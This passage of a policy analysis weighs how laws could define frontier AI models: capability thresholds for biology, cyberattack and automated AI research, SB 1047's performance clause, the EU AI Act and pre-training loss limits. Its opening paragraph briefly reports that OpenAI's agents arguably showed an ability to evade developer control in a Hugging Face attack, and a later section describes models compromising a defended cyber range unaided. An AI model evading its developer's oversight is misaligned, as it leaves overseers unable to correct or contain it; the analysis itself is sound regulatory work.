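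Any list of traits without minimum levels carries that danger. California's 2025 draft listed the ability to evade a developer's control, and OpenAI's agents arguably showed it in the Hugging Face attack. How much this matters depends on what the law does once a model is covered. A duty to publish test results can cover every leading model at fairly low cost, but a ban that covers them would shut down products that more than a billion people use. The sponsors may accept some of those shutdowns, since their bill would also pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress.

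### Biology: a trial that found no clear effect

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI model, withhold it from others and compare how they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of this kind with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

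OpenAI had reached a different conclusion in April 2025, when it reported, based on its own evaluations, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Both findings can be right, because a model may contain a great deal of biological knowledge while its user still fails at the lab work. But they would lead to different decisions under a threshold defined only as "meaningful help".

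A trial of this size can also miss effects that matter. Suppose researchers divide 153 people into two equal groups, and half of those without AI succeed. The success rate with AI would have to be about 72% for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The trial would usually miss a rise from 50% to 60%, which a regulator might well care about if the weapon could kill very large numbers of people. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect from those models, but only weak evidence that they had no effect.

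The trial also took months to produce an answer, and by then developers had newer models. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for non-novel weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

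Anthropic's two thresholds have changed. The December 2025 version of the higher one applied to models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and help with novel weapons was only one example. A company can revise its policy whenever it learns something. If a statute adopted "the developer's threshold", each revision would change the law.

### Cyberattack: a clear result under artificial conditions

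Hacking is easier to test, because evaluators can build a realistic simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and let the model attack it. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

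The network had strong defences and no planted way in, and both models did original security research. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. A regulator that had used that easier network to set its threshold would have needed a harder test within months.

The conditions of the test affect what a law could conclude from it:

- **Safeguards were off.** This is reasonable for a capability trigger, since someone who steals a model or gets around its safeguards can use everything it is able to do.
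- **Nobody was defending the network.** A real company might notice the attack and respond, so the result says less about how often real attacks would succeed.
- **A setup error gave the models extra starting access.** The developer of a regulated model would almost certainly raise this on appeal, and a regulator would probably have to repeat the test.

The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. That seems fair, because the models succeeded so consistently on such a hard network. But the rating still depends on a judgement about how far success on a simulated network carries over to real ones. A legal threshold could avoid that judgement by specifying the network, the permitted starting access and the required success rate. This would make the threshold much easier to apply, but tie it a little less directly to the harm that the law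 is meant to prevent.

### AI research: a threshold met on expectations

Automated AI research is the hardest of the three capabilities to assess because no single task amounts to doing it. Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses the speed of progress instead. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's two conditions. First, the company must "observe or expect" capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI doing research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

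In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and METR, the outside evaluator, differed on whether Anthropic had met this threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already met the definition of dramatic acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

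METR had unusually good evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

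A legal threshold of 2 would fall well inside that range. Whether it was met would also depend on small choices of wording. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If the law counted only AI's share, a simple calculation would give 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the earlier rate, which is below the threshold. Anthropic's wording, by contrast, requires only that AI is a plausible cause of the doubling.

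The choice of what to measure would matter even more. Cotra argues that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in research labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten times, with wide uncertainty. A company could therefore have only just reached a threshold of doubled overall progress when it is already far past a threshold of researchers working five times as fast.

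Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's estimate but only weakly supports it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. It also found that people answer such questions unreliably.

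Outsiders would have had trouble reaching any of these conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks someone who saw only public models could have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Data on unreleased models ruled that out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence were unsure what it showed, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

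The words "or expect" let Anthropic act before the evidence was complete, which is useful for a danger that could grow quickly. If a statute used the same words, a developer that expected little progress or avoided making forecasts would stay outside the law, while a more candid competitor would come under it. To prevent this, the regulator would need its own access to the internal data and the power to substitute its own forecast.

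### Which wording could a regulator or court apply?

Lawmakers can write a dangerous-capability threshold as a test score, as an effect in the real world or as a judgement by experts.

| Wording | Illustration | Who could apply it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | The model compromises a named network in at least half of its runs | A regulator, directly. A court could check whether the tester followed the rules | Dangers outside the test, and real defences that the test leaves out |
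| Real-world effect | The model gives novices meaningful uplift | A court, with expert witnesses, and most easily after harm has occurred | Effects that are too small or too recent for a trial to find |
| Expert judgement | A named authority finds that the model substantially speeds up AI research | A regulator with access to internal evidence. A court could review its reasons | Evidence that the experts never see, and consistency from one case to the next |

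A test score makes it clearest to developers whether a rule applies to them, because they can run the test themselves. However, the score is only as useful as the test is at predicting harm. Hacking tests are fairly close to the real harm, but a written biology exam is much further from it because it leaves out the practical work that may stop a novice.

A trigger defined by an effect, such as "meaningful uplift", describes what lawmakers care about. Its vagueness alone doesn't rule it out, because courts already apply vague standards such as "reasonable care". But courts usually apply them to something that has already happened, and a trigger has to work beforehand. Some researchers would go further and define thresholds by the likelihood and severity of harm. Raman and colleagues reply that for rare catastrophes, such estimates tend to produce a very broad range instead of a clear line.

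Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than which adjective the threshold uses. The trial by Hong and colleagues would make it very hard for a regulator to prove that mid-2025 models gave novices meaningful uplift, but it is probably too small for a developer to show that they did not. The early draft of SB 1047 put the burden on the developer, which had to rule out a hazardous capability. Raman and colleagues favour thresholds with a margin of safety. One way to provide that margin would be to cover any model for which the developer cannot rule out serious uplift, though such a rule would also cover some harmless models.

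Experts can use interviews, internal data and several imperfect tests at once, and for AI research there is currently no good substitute for their judgement. Expert judgement also gives a developer the least warning of how a case will be decided. A court could reasonably check whether the authority considered the right evidence and explained its conclusion, but it could do little with reasons that the developer had been allowed to redact. A statute that relies on experts therefore has to give them, and any reviewing court, confidential access to the evidence.

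These differences are a reason to word the trigger differently for each danger. For cyberattack, a named test with fixed conditions is already practical. For biology, the law could state the dangerous effect and require the developer to rule it out, using tests and trials as evidence. For AI research, an authority would have to decide case by case, at least until someone finds a measure that gives similar results when different people use it.

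## Covering smaller models and following the most capable ones

A compute trigger misses any model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold, however capable it is. Lawmakers have tried to cover such models in two ways. A performance-equivalence clause keeps the compute threshold but adds models that perform as well as one above it, so the standard of comparison stays where the legislature set it. A frontier-relative definition covers models close to the best ones of the day, regardless of what it took to train them, so its standard rises as better models appear.

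### The clause in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, had a performance-equivalence clause until June of that year. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version of 5 June, still shows the deleted wording. The bill covered a model that met either of two tests:

1. Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations.
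2. Its developer used enough computing power that the model "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations "in 2024".

The comparison was to use benchmarks "commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models. The aim was to keep covering dangerous models as training became more efficient, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing that April.

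The clause depended on the words "in 2024". Without them, the standard in 2027 would be a model trained on 10^26 operations with the methods of 2027. A developer using the same methods and less compute would normally fall short of that, so the clause would have added almost nothing to the first test. With the year fixed, each gain in efficiency brought more models under the clause. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, a developer in 2027 could match a 2024 model trained on 10^26 operations with 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. That is below even the EU's threshold.

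The standard was hard to apply in 2024 because there was no model above 10^26 operations to compare with. Wiener told the committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25, and Grok-3, the first above 10^26, came later. Developers would have had to estimate such a model's performance from smaller ones. Naming an existing model and its scores would have been simpler, but it would also have set a lower threshold.

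The committee also noted that the bill did not specify who decides which benchmarks are "commonly used." Choosing them would have become harder over time, because developers drop old benchmarks once the best models saturate them, and models from 2024 may never have been tested on the new ones. By 2027, the newest models and those from 2024 might have few tests in common, and a regulator would have needed something like the joint scale behind Epoch AI's index to compare them.

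### Why the clause disappeared

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's definition gave "little to no certainty" in practice and would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that because small models can be riskier than large ones, the bill would burden responsible developers of strong models and miss small malicious models. The complaint about certainty was fair. The prediction of obsolescence applies much more to a bare compute threshold than to a clause designed to keep up with efficiency gains.

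MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, written in the week of the change, reports that other critics feared the clause's wording, "similar or greater performance", would eventually bring in smaller models. A rough cost estimate supports their concern. Jack Clark of Anthropic roughly estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million in early 2024. At that price, the 3.7 × 10^24 operations in the example above would cost about $2.6 million, which many startups could afford.

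Wiener told a town hall meeting that "we're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener*, and announced that the bill would apply only to models costing at least $100 million to train. The 5 June amendment added that cost condition to the 10^26 threshold and deleted the performance clause.

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, objected that an "or" had become an "and". *SB 1047 Is Weakened* argues that the law would now grow weaker over time instead of stronger, because $100 million buys more computing every year. At Clark's price, it already bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Mowshowitz concluded that the change substantially reduced the bill's reach, but hoped it would not matter much in practice, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million and the developers of smaller ones could have claimed an exemption anyway.

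This "limited duty exemption" addressed the worry that the bill would cover harmless models. A developer could claim it by showing that its model was no more capable than one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or than another exempt model. The threshold for coverage therefore stayed fixed, but models could become exempt as evidence built up that a given level of capability was safe. The comparison was too loose because it was based on general capability, and a specialised biology model could be weaker overall than an exempt model but more dangerous. An earlier wording was stricter because it also required the model to do worse on every relevant benchmark.

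The exemption lasted only a couple of weeks longer than the performance clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists the exemption's removal among the committee's amendments. The California Legislature's final text of September had neither provision. It let a state agency revise the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million condition would have remained, so lowering the threshold would not have covered cheap, strong models.

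### "Most advanced" in the EU AI Act

EU law uses a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve. Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds similar wording in the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, but it finds no agreed definition of "frontier AI".

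Article 3(64) has no compute condition, so it also covers small models if their capabilities match those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model enters the systemic-risk class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. But a developer's duty to notify the Commission depends on compute. A strong model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can therefore fall under the Act's extra obligations without its developer having to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model itself or hear about it from its scientific panel.

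The definition leaves several things open.

The Act does not list the most advanced models, specify how many there are, or set a margin for how close to the best a model must be. If "the most advanced models" means the single best model, a new leader with a clear advantage would be the only one covered. The guidelines treat having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst" the most advanced models, which suggests a group. But this is circular, because which models belong to the group is still undecided. The size of the group greatly affects how much the law covers, as the choice of reference model did in the Joint Research Centre study.

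A model may beat the most capable models at mathematics but trail them at programming. The Act does not specify whether it has to match them on every capability, on average or on one important skill.

The Commission's guidelines state that the level is not fixed and that the Commission will judge a model against the leaders "at the time of notification". This rejects another possible reading of the Act, in which "recorded" could refer to the models that existed when the Act was adopted. An earlier set of answers, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, describes systemic-risk models as the most advanced "at any given point in time". These are the Commission's interpretations, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the meaning.

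A developer that can foresee crossing 10^25 operations must notify the Commission before training ends. To argue that its model will not be among the most advanced, it must compare a forecast of the finished model with the leading models at the time of notification. Those models may be well behind the state of the art by the time the new one is released, so the rule is stricter than a comparison at release would be.

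The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities, so a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that other models are clearly more capable, even if its own model could still do serious harm. The Commission can still designate a model with an "equivalent" impact, based on factors such as its number of users, and it accepts in its published answers that some models behind the state of the art may pose systemic risks. It can use this power to keep regulating a widely used older model as a systemic risk, but it is less clear that the power would work for a model with few users and one dangerous skill.

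### One small model under both rules

Suppose a developer releases a small model in January 2027 that performs as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model from June 2024. Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, so the new model also scores 130. Its training took 4 × 10^24 operations, too few to meet any of the compute triggers.

The fixed rule covers every model that scores at least 130. It is a cleaner version of SB 1047's clause because it is based on a real model, which that clause lacked.

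The moving rule is the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and quoted in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). It covers a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. In January 2027, those older models include Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 154, so the rule covers a new model only if it scores more than 154.

| Model | Score | Fixed rule | Moving rule |
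|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged in June 2024 | 130 | Covered | Covered |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged in January 2027 | 130 | Covered | Not covered |
| New small model, January 2027 | 130 | Covered | Not covered |
| New small model that matches the leaders of January 2027 | Above 154 | Covered | Covered |

The second row shows a problem with the moving rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same abilities in both years, but the rule no longer covers it because better models exist. If a score of 130 was dangerous enough to regulate in 2024, the moving rule now exempts a dangerous model, along with every cheaper model that has the same abilities. If 130 was harmless, the fixed rule was wrong from the start and now covers a growing number of harmless models. Neither rule contains the information needed to tell whether 130 is dangerous.

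The best argument for a moving threshold is the number of models a fixed one would cover. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10^26. A fixed performance threshold would add all the efficient models below those compute levels. When they instead counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median stayed at 14 to 16 a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that. But some of this stability comes from their assumption that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models in roughly the same proportions. Like other compute triggers, a rule based on distance from the largest run would also miss the efficient models that these clauses are meant to cover.

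Safety is also a reason to concentrate on the most capable models. New abilities tend to appear in them first, so they are the most likely to bring dangers that nobody has thought of yet. This is a good reason to examine them closely, but it doesn't justify exempting older models whose dangers are already known.

### The Center for Data Innovation's proposal

In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation proposed that the US Congress direct a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to write a "dynamic definition" of frontier models in consultation with the private sector. CAISI would base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier AI laws address, mainly mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and would have a process for updating it regularly.

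The proposal aims to stop the law from covering more and more models whose developers would pay for audits and risk frameworks with no safety benefit. It also aims to keep the states' definitions consistent, because the Center expects them to diverge if nobody updates them together. A single federal definition would probably help with consistency, as long as states adopted it or Congress required them to.

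The first aim is harder, because the proposal combines two standards that can conflict. A definition based on "capabilities relevant to the risks" is absolute, since a model either can or can't help someone cause mass casualties. But the Center also wants the category to stay focused on a "relatively small number of models", and it cites Article 3(64), which is based on rank, as a law that already takes the right approach. The two standards cover the same models as long as only a few are dangerous. If 40 developers had models in 2029 that could substantially help make a biological weapon, the first standard would cover all 40, while the second would give CAISI a reason to raise the threshold until most of them were excluded.

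A model's danger does not depend on its rank, so in that case the first standard should take priority. The text can be read that way, because it describes the small group as models "whose capabilities warrant exceptional regulation", which makes the group's size a prediction about how many models will qualify. Congress would have to make this explicit, because industry would otherwise press CAISI to keep the list short, and CAISI could cite the statute's wording to justify doing so.

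A capability line can still move. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, defines frontier models by whether they could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, regardless of how they rank against other models. It still calls the category dynamic, because a model can stop qualifying when society's defences improve or people understand the risk better. For cyberattack, this could happen fairly often. If software companies have fixed all the flaws that a 2024 model could exploit, that model is less dangerous than it was. In biology, better chatbots don't make older ones less dangerous, and the danger falls only if defences such as vaccines or the screening of DNA orders improve.

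CAISI could therefore follow a rule of lowering the line when tests reveal a danger at a lower level of ability than expected, and raising it only after publishing evidence that models below the new line are no longer dangerous. The existence of better models would not count as evidence. SB 1047's exemption worked on a similar principle, although it exempted models one at a time. The main drawback is that the category of covered models might grow large, and Congress would then have to lighten the duties for less risky models or pay for a bigger regulator.

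The proposal also leaves CAISI the difficult task of deciding what the capabilities are and how to measure them. A dynamic definition with vague thresholds would be no easier to apply than "meaningful uplift".

### When a rival's release changes a model's status

A competitor's product launch can change a company's legal duties if the line moves with the best model. Suppose a law covers every model within 10 points of the best one on a capability index. The best model scores 154, so the line is at 144 and a model that scores 146 is covered. A rival then releases a model that scores 160. The line rises to 150, and the law no longer covers the model that scores 146, although that model hasn't changed. A company could also end its duties for its own older models by releasing a stronger one. If it had published an older model for anyone to download, the copies would remain in use after those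 duties ended.

If the rival later withdrew its model, the line would fall back to 144, and the first company would have to restart its risk assessments and incident reporting.

A time lag makes it much easier to predict when a model will drop out of coverage. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, a rival's model doesn't count until it has been in wide use for a year, so a company can see well in advance when its own model will drop out. *Frontier AI Auditing* builds in the same delay by covering models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The delay also keeps recent models under supervision for longer. It doesn't answer the objection about danger, since a model that was dangerous when new will usually still be dangerous 12 months later.

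The EU's rules only partly solve this problem. They judge a model at the time of notification, so its status does not change with every new release, but the Commission's guidelines do not explain what happens when a leading model falls behind. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons". Much stronger competitors might count as such a reason, and the Commission has said that the group of systemic-risk models may change as the state of the art advances. For a model classified through the compute presumption, the guidelines describe a challenge made with the notification but no equivalent later review. Such models may therefore stay in the class indefinitely, which is safer but fits badly with a definition that is supposed to change with the state of the art.

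### Whether unreleased models count

Leading developers use some models internally without releasing them. If these counted as the "most advanced", they would raise the threshold for everyone else. Other companies could not know the threshold, and a regulator could not publish it without revealing how capable the unreleased models were. A developer could also escape the rules for its public models by reporting a much stronger private one.

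The Frontier Model Forum avoids this by counting only widely deployed models. The EU probably reaches the same result, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The abilities of an internal model used this way therefore don't count among those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Leaving internal models out keeps the threshold lower, so it covers more released models, which is the more cautious choice.

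Whether the law applies to the unreleased model itself is a separate question. A comparison with public models could easily show that it is more capable than all of them, so it would meet a frontier-relative definition. The obstacle in the EU is the requirement that a developer place the model on the market. According to the Commission's published answers, a model built into the developer's own working system also counts as being on the market, unless its use is purely internal and does not affect people's rights. That exception does not cover systemic-risk models, so a developer has to decide whether its internal model matches the most advanced public ones before it can know whether the model legally counts as being on the market.

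## Acting before a model can be tested

Nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, but some legal duties are most useful before then. A thief can copy a model as soon as its developer has saved it, and strong protection against theft takes a long time to build. A developer can also use a model in its own research well before releasing it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepted that a trigger based on capabilities would be more direct than one based on compute, but objected that governments often learn about a model's capabilities only after training or even release.

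Belfield therefore relied on compute, which a developer knows in advance, and proposed duties that start before or during training. The developer would notify the government of a planned training run and describe how it protects the model's weights (its trained parameters). Later, it might also have to submit a written case that the run is acceptably safe. Security was poor at the time, and no company had reached level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A developer at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. Belfield's plan assumed that compute would keep driving progress, and he accepted that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for it. Those improvements have since arrived, which raises the question of whether the same duties could start from a predicted capability.

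### What a developer knows at each stage

| Stage | What the developer can know | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The compute budget and a forecast of the pre-training loss | Nearly all specific abilities |
| Pre-training | The loss so far and rough test scores from saved copies | How much reinforcement learning will add |
| Reinforcement learning | Test scores that get closer to those of the finished model | The final scores |
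| Internal use | Full test results and the model's behaviour in daily work | How outsiders will use or misuse it |
| Release | How the public uses it | What other people will build from it |

Laws most easily miss the stage when a company uses a model internally. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lowest loss on the curve Anthropic published in December 2026 belongs to a system that the company uses internally and has not released. A test just before release would come too late to limit what such a system does inside the company. A test at the end of training would be early enough for that, but too late to start building defences against theft.

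### Forecasts and checkpoints

Developers can forecast a model's loss fairly well because it follows power laws, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. The simplest form is L = aC^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that developers estimate from small training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the loss by about 11%.

A law's trigger depends on a model's abilities, though, and predicting those from loss adds another source of error. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of forecasting how well models will work as agents. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure, such as the first principal component of several benchmarks, and use that to predict the score.

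Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the same work, gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation (the effort put into the agent's tools and prompts). A law that relied on a forecast would have to specify which one. The summary's forecasts also start from release dates, so two models released on the same day would get the same prediction. Such forecasts help a regulator decide which tests it will need next year, but they are little help in predicting whether a particular model will cross a line.

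Trends can also change. Epoch AI notes that its own index began rising faster in April 2024, and that progress on METR's Time Horizon benchmark, which measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, accelerated by 40% in October 2024. A forecast made in early 2024 from the earlier trends would have been too low for both measures.

**Checkpoints**, which are saved copies of an unfinished model, give better evidence, but only after training has started. A developer or an outside evaluator can test them while training continues. Belfield wanted independent evaluations throughout training. To get a warning in time, a regulator could set a warning threshold below the legal threshold by at least as much as a model might gain before the next test. If the legal threshold were 150 on a capability index and models gained up to 5 points between tests, the warning threshold would have to be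 145 or lower.

A checkpoint from pre-training follows instructions and uses tools poorly, so it would score much lower on a hacking test than the finished model. Evaluators can correct for some of this by briefly training a copy to act as an assistant. Checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage are much closer to the finished model. Some developers already state in their safety frameworks when they will run capability assessments, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, so a law could start by holding developers to a published schedule.

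### Duties that start from a prediction

Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. The condition assumes a finished model, since Article 51, in the text reproduced by Prighter, refers to capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Early notice is possible because the Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. A developer has to reserve its chips in advance, so it knows beforehand that it will cross that threshold.

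A developer cannot be certain before testing that its model will score 150 on a capability index. Suppose its best forecast is 147, with a standard error of 3 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of reaching 150 is about 16%. Under the wording "known that it will be met", the developer could reasonably decide not to notify. A capability trigger would instead need to set a probability, for example by requiring notification once the chance exceeds 10%.

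A developer could then submit lower forecasts than it believes. Lawmakers could make this harder by requiring it to submit the forecasts it uses for its own budget and release decisions. The regulator could also compare past forecasts with later test results to identify a developer that always forecasts too low.

Early versions of California's SB 1047 used predictions to exempt models. A developer had to decide before training whether its model would be weak enough to qualify for the limited duty exemption. To claim the exemption, the developer had to certify its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, before training began, it had to secure the model, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It could still test the finished model and claim the exemption then.

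This made precaution the default whenever a developer was unsure. A company building a model much like existing ones could use them for comparison and might avoid the duties, but a company building the largest model ever would have no comparable model and would have to take precautions. This is sensible for security, because precautions may come too late if developers wait until they are certain.

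Under the bill, a developer that mistakenly claimed the exemption in good faith also stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. But by then the model would have gone through all of its training without the required security, and correcting the error would not recover any weights that had been stolen.

### Pre-training loss as an early warning

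In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. A developer can measure perplexity during pre-training.

Perplexity is another way of expressing a language model's loss. At each step in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the three values are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. In this example, perplexity is about 2.15, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

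OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70.

Loss has a clear advantage over compute as an early signal because it also falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Loss has also stayed useful longer than many benchmarks, which have become too easy for models, as Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

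Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The commitment would be voluntary, but a legislature could turn it into a trigger by having duties begin when a model's forecast loss is below, say, 0.70.

How much warning this would give depends on the rate of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years. At the new rate it would take less than five months, which is too little time for a company to build strong security from scratch.

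The sharp bend in the curve comes from one company's data. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits there is little test data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

The level of a limit would also be partly a guess. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged:

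- losses are hard to compare between companies;
- a loss figure is not tied to test results that anyone can act on;
- loss ignores progress made outside pre-training;
- nobody knows how low it can go.

The second weakness matters most for a legal trigger. Unlike a score on a hacking test, which gives some evidence of hacking ability, a loss of 0.70 does not identify any particular danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

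### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

**It misses reinforcement learning.** The three Claude Sonnet models, whose index scores rose by 10 points while their losses barely changed, are one example, and OpenAI's models show a larger gap. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures, with scores from Anthropic's internal index:

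| Model | Approximate pre-training loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the same scores and draws the same conclusion. The problem extends well beyond these two models. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pre-training loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, so almost all of its progress in that period came from stages after pre-training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws based on pre-training scale could run into this problem.

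According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on its capability but no upper bound. A legislature could still treat a low loss as a good reason to bring a model under early duties, but it should never exempt a model because its loss is high.

**Loss is easy to manipulate.** A developer could change its training or the format of the test so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Kaplan thinks this would cost a developer almost nothing. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, because it gives Z a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. A company might also have good reasons for some changes, such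 as training on a different objective or using a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

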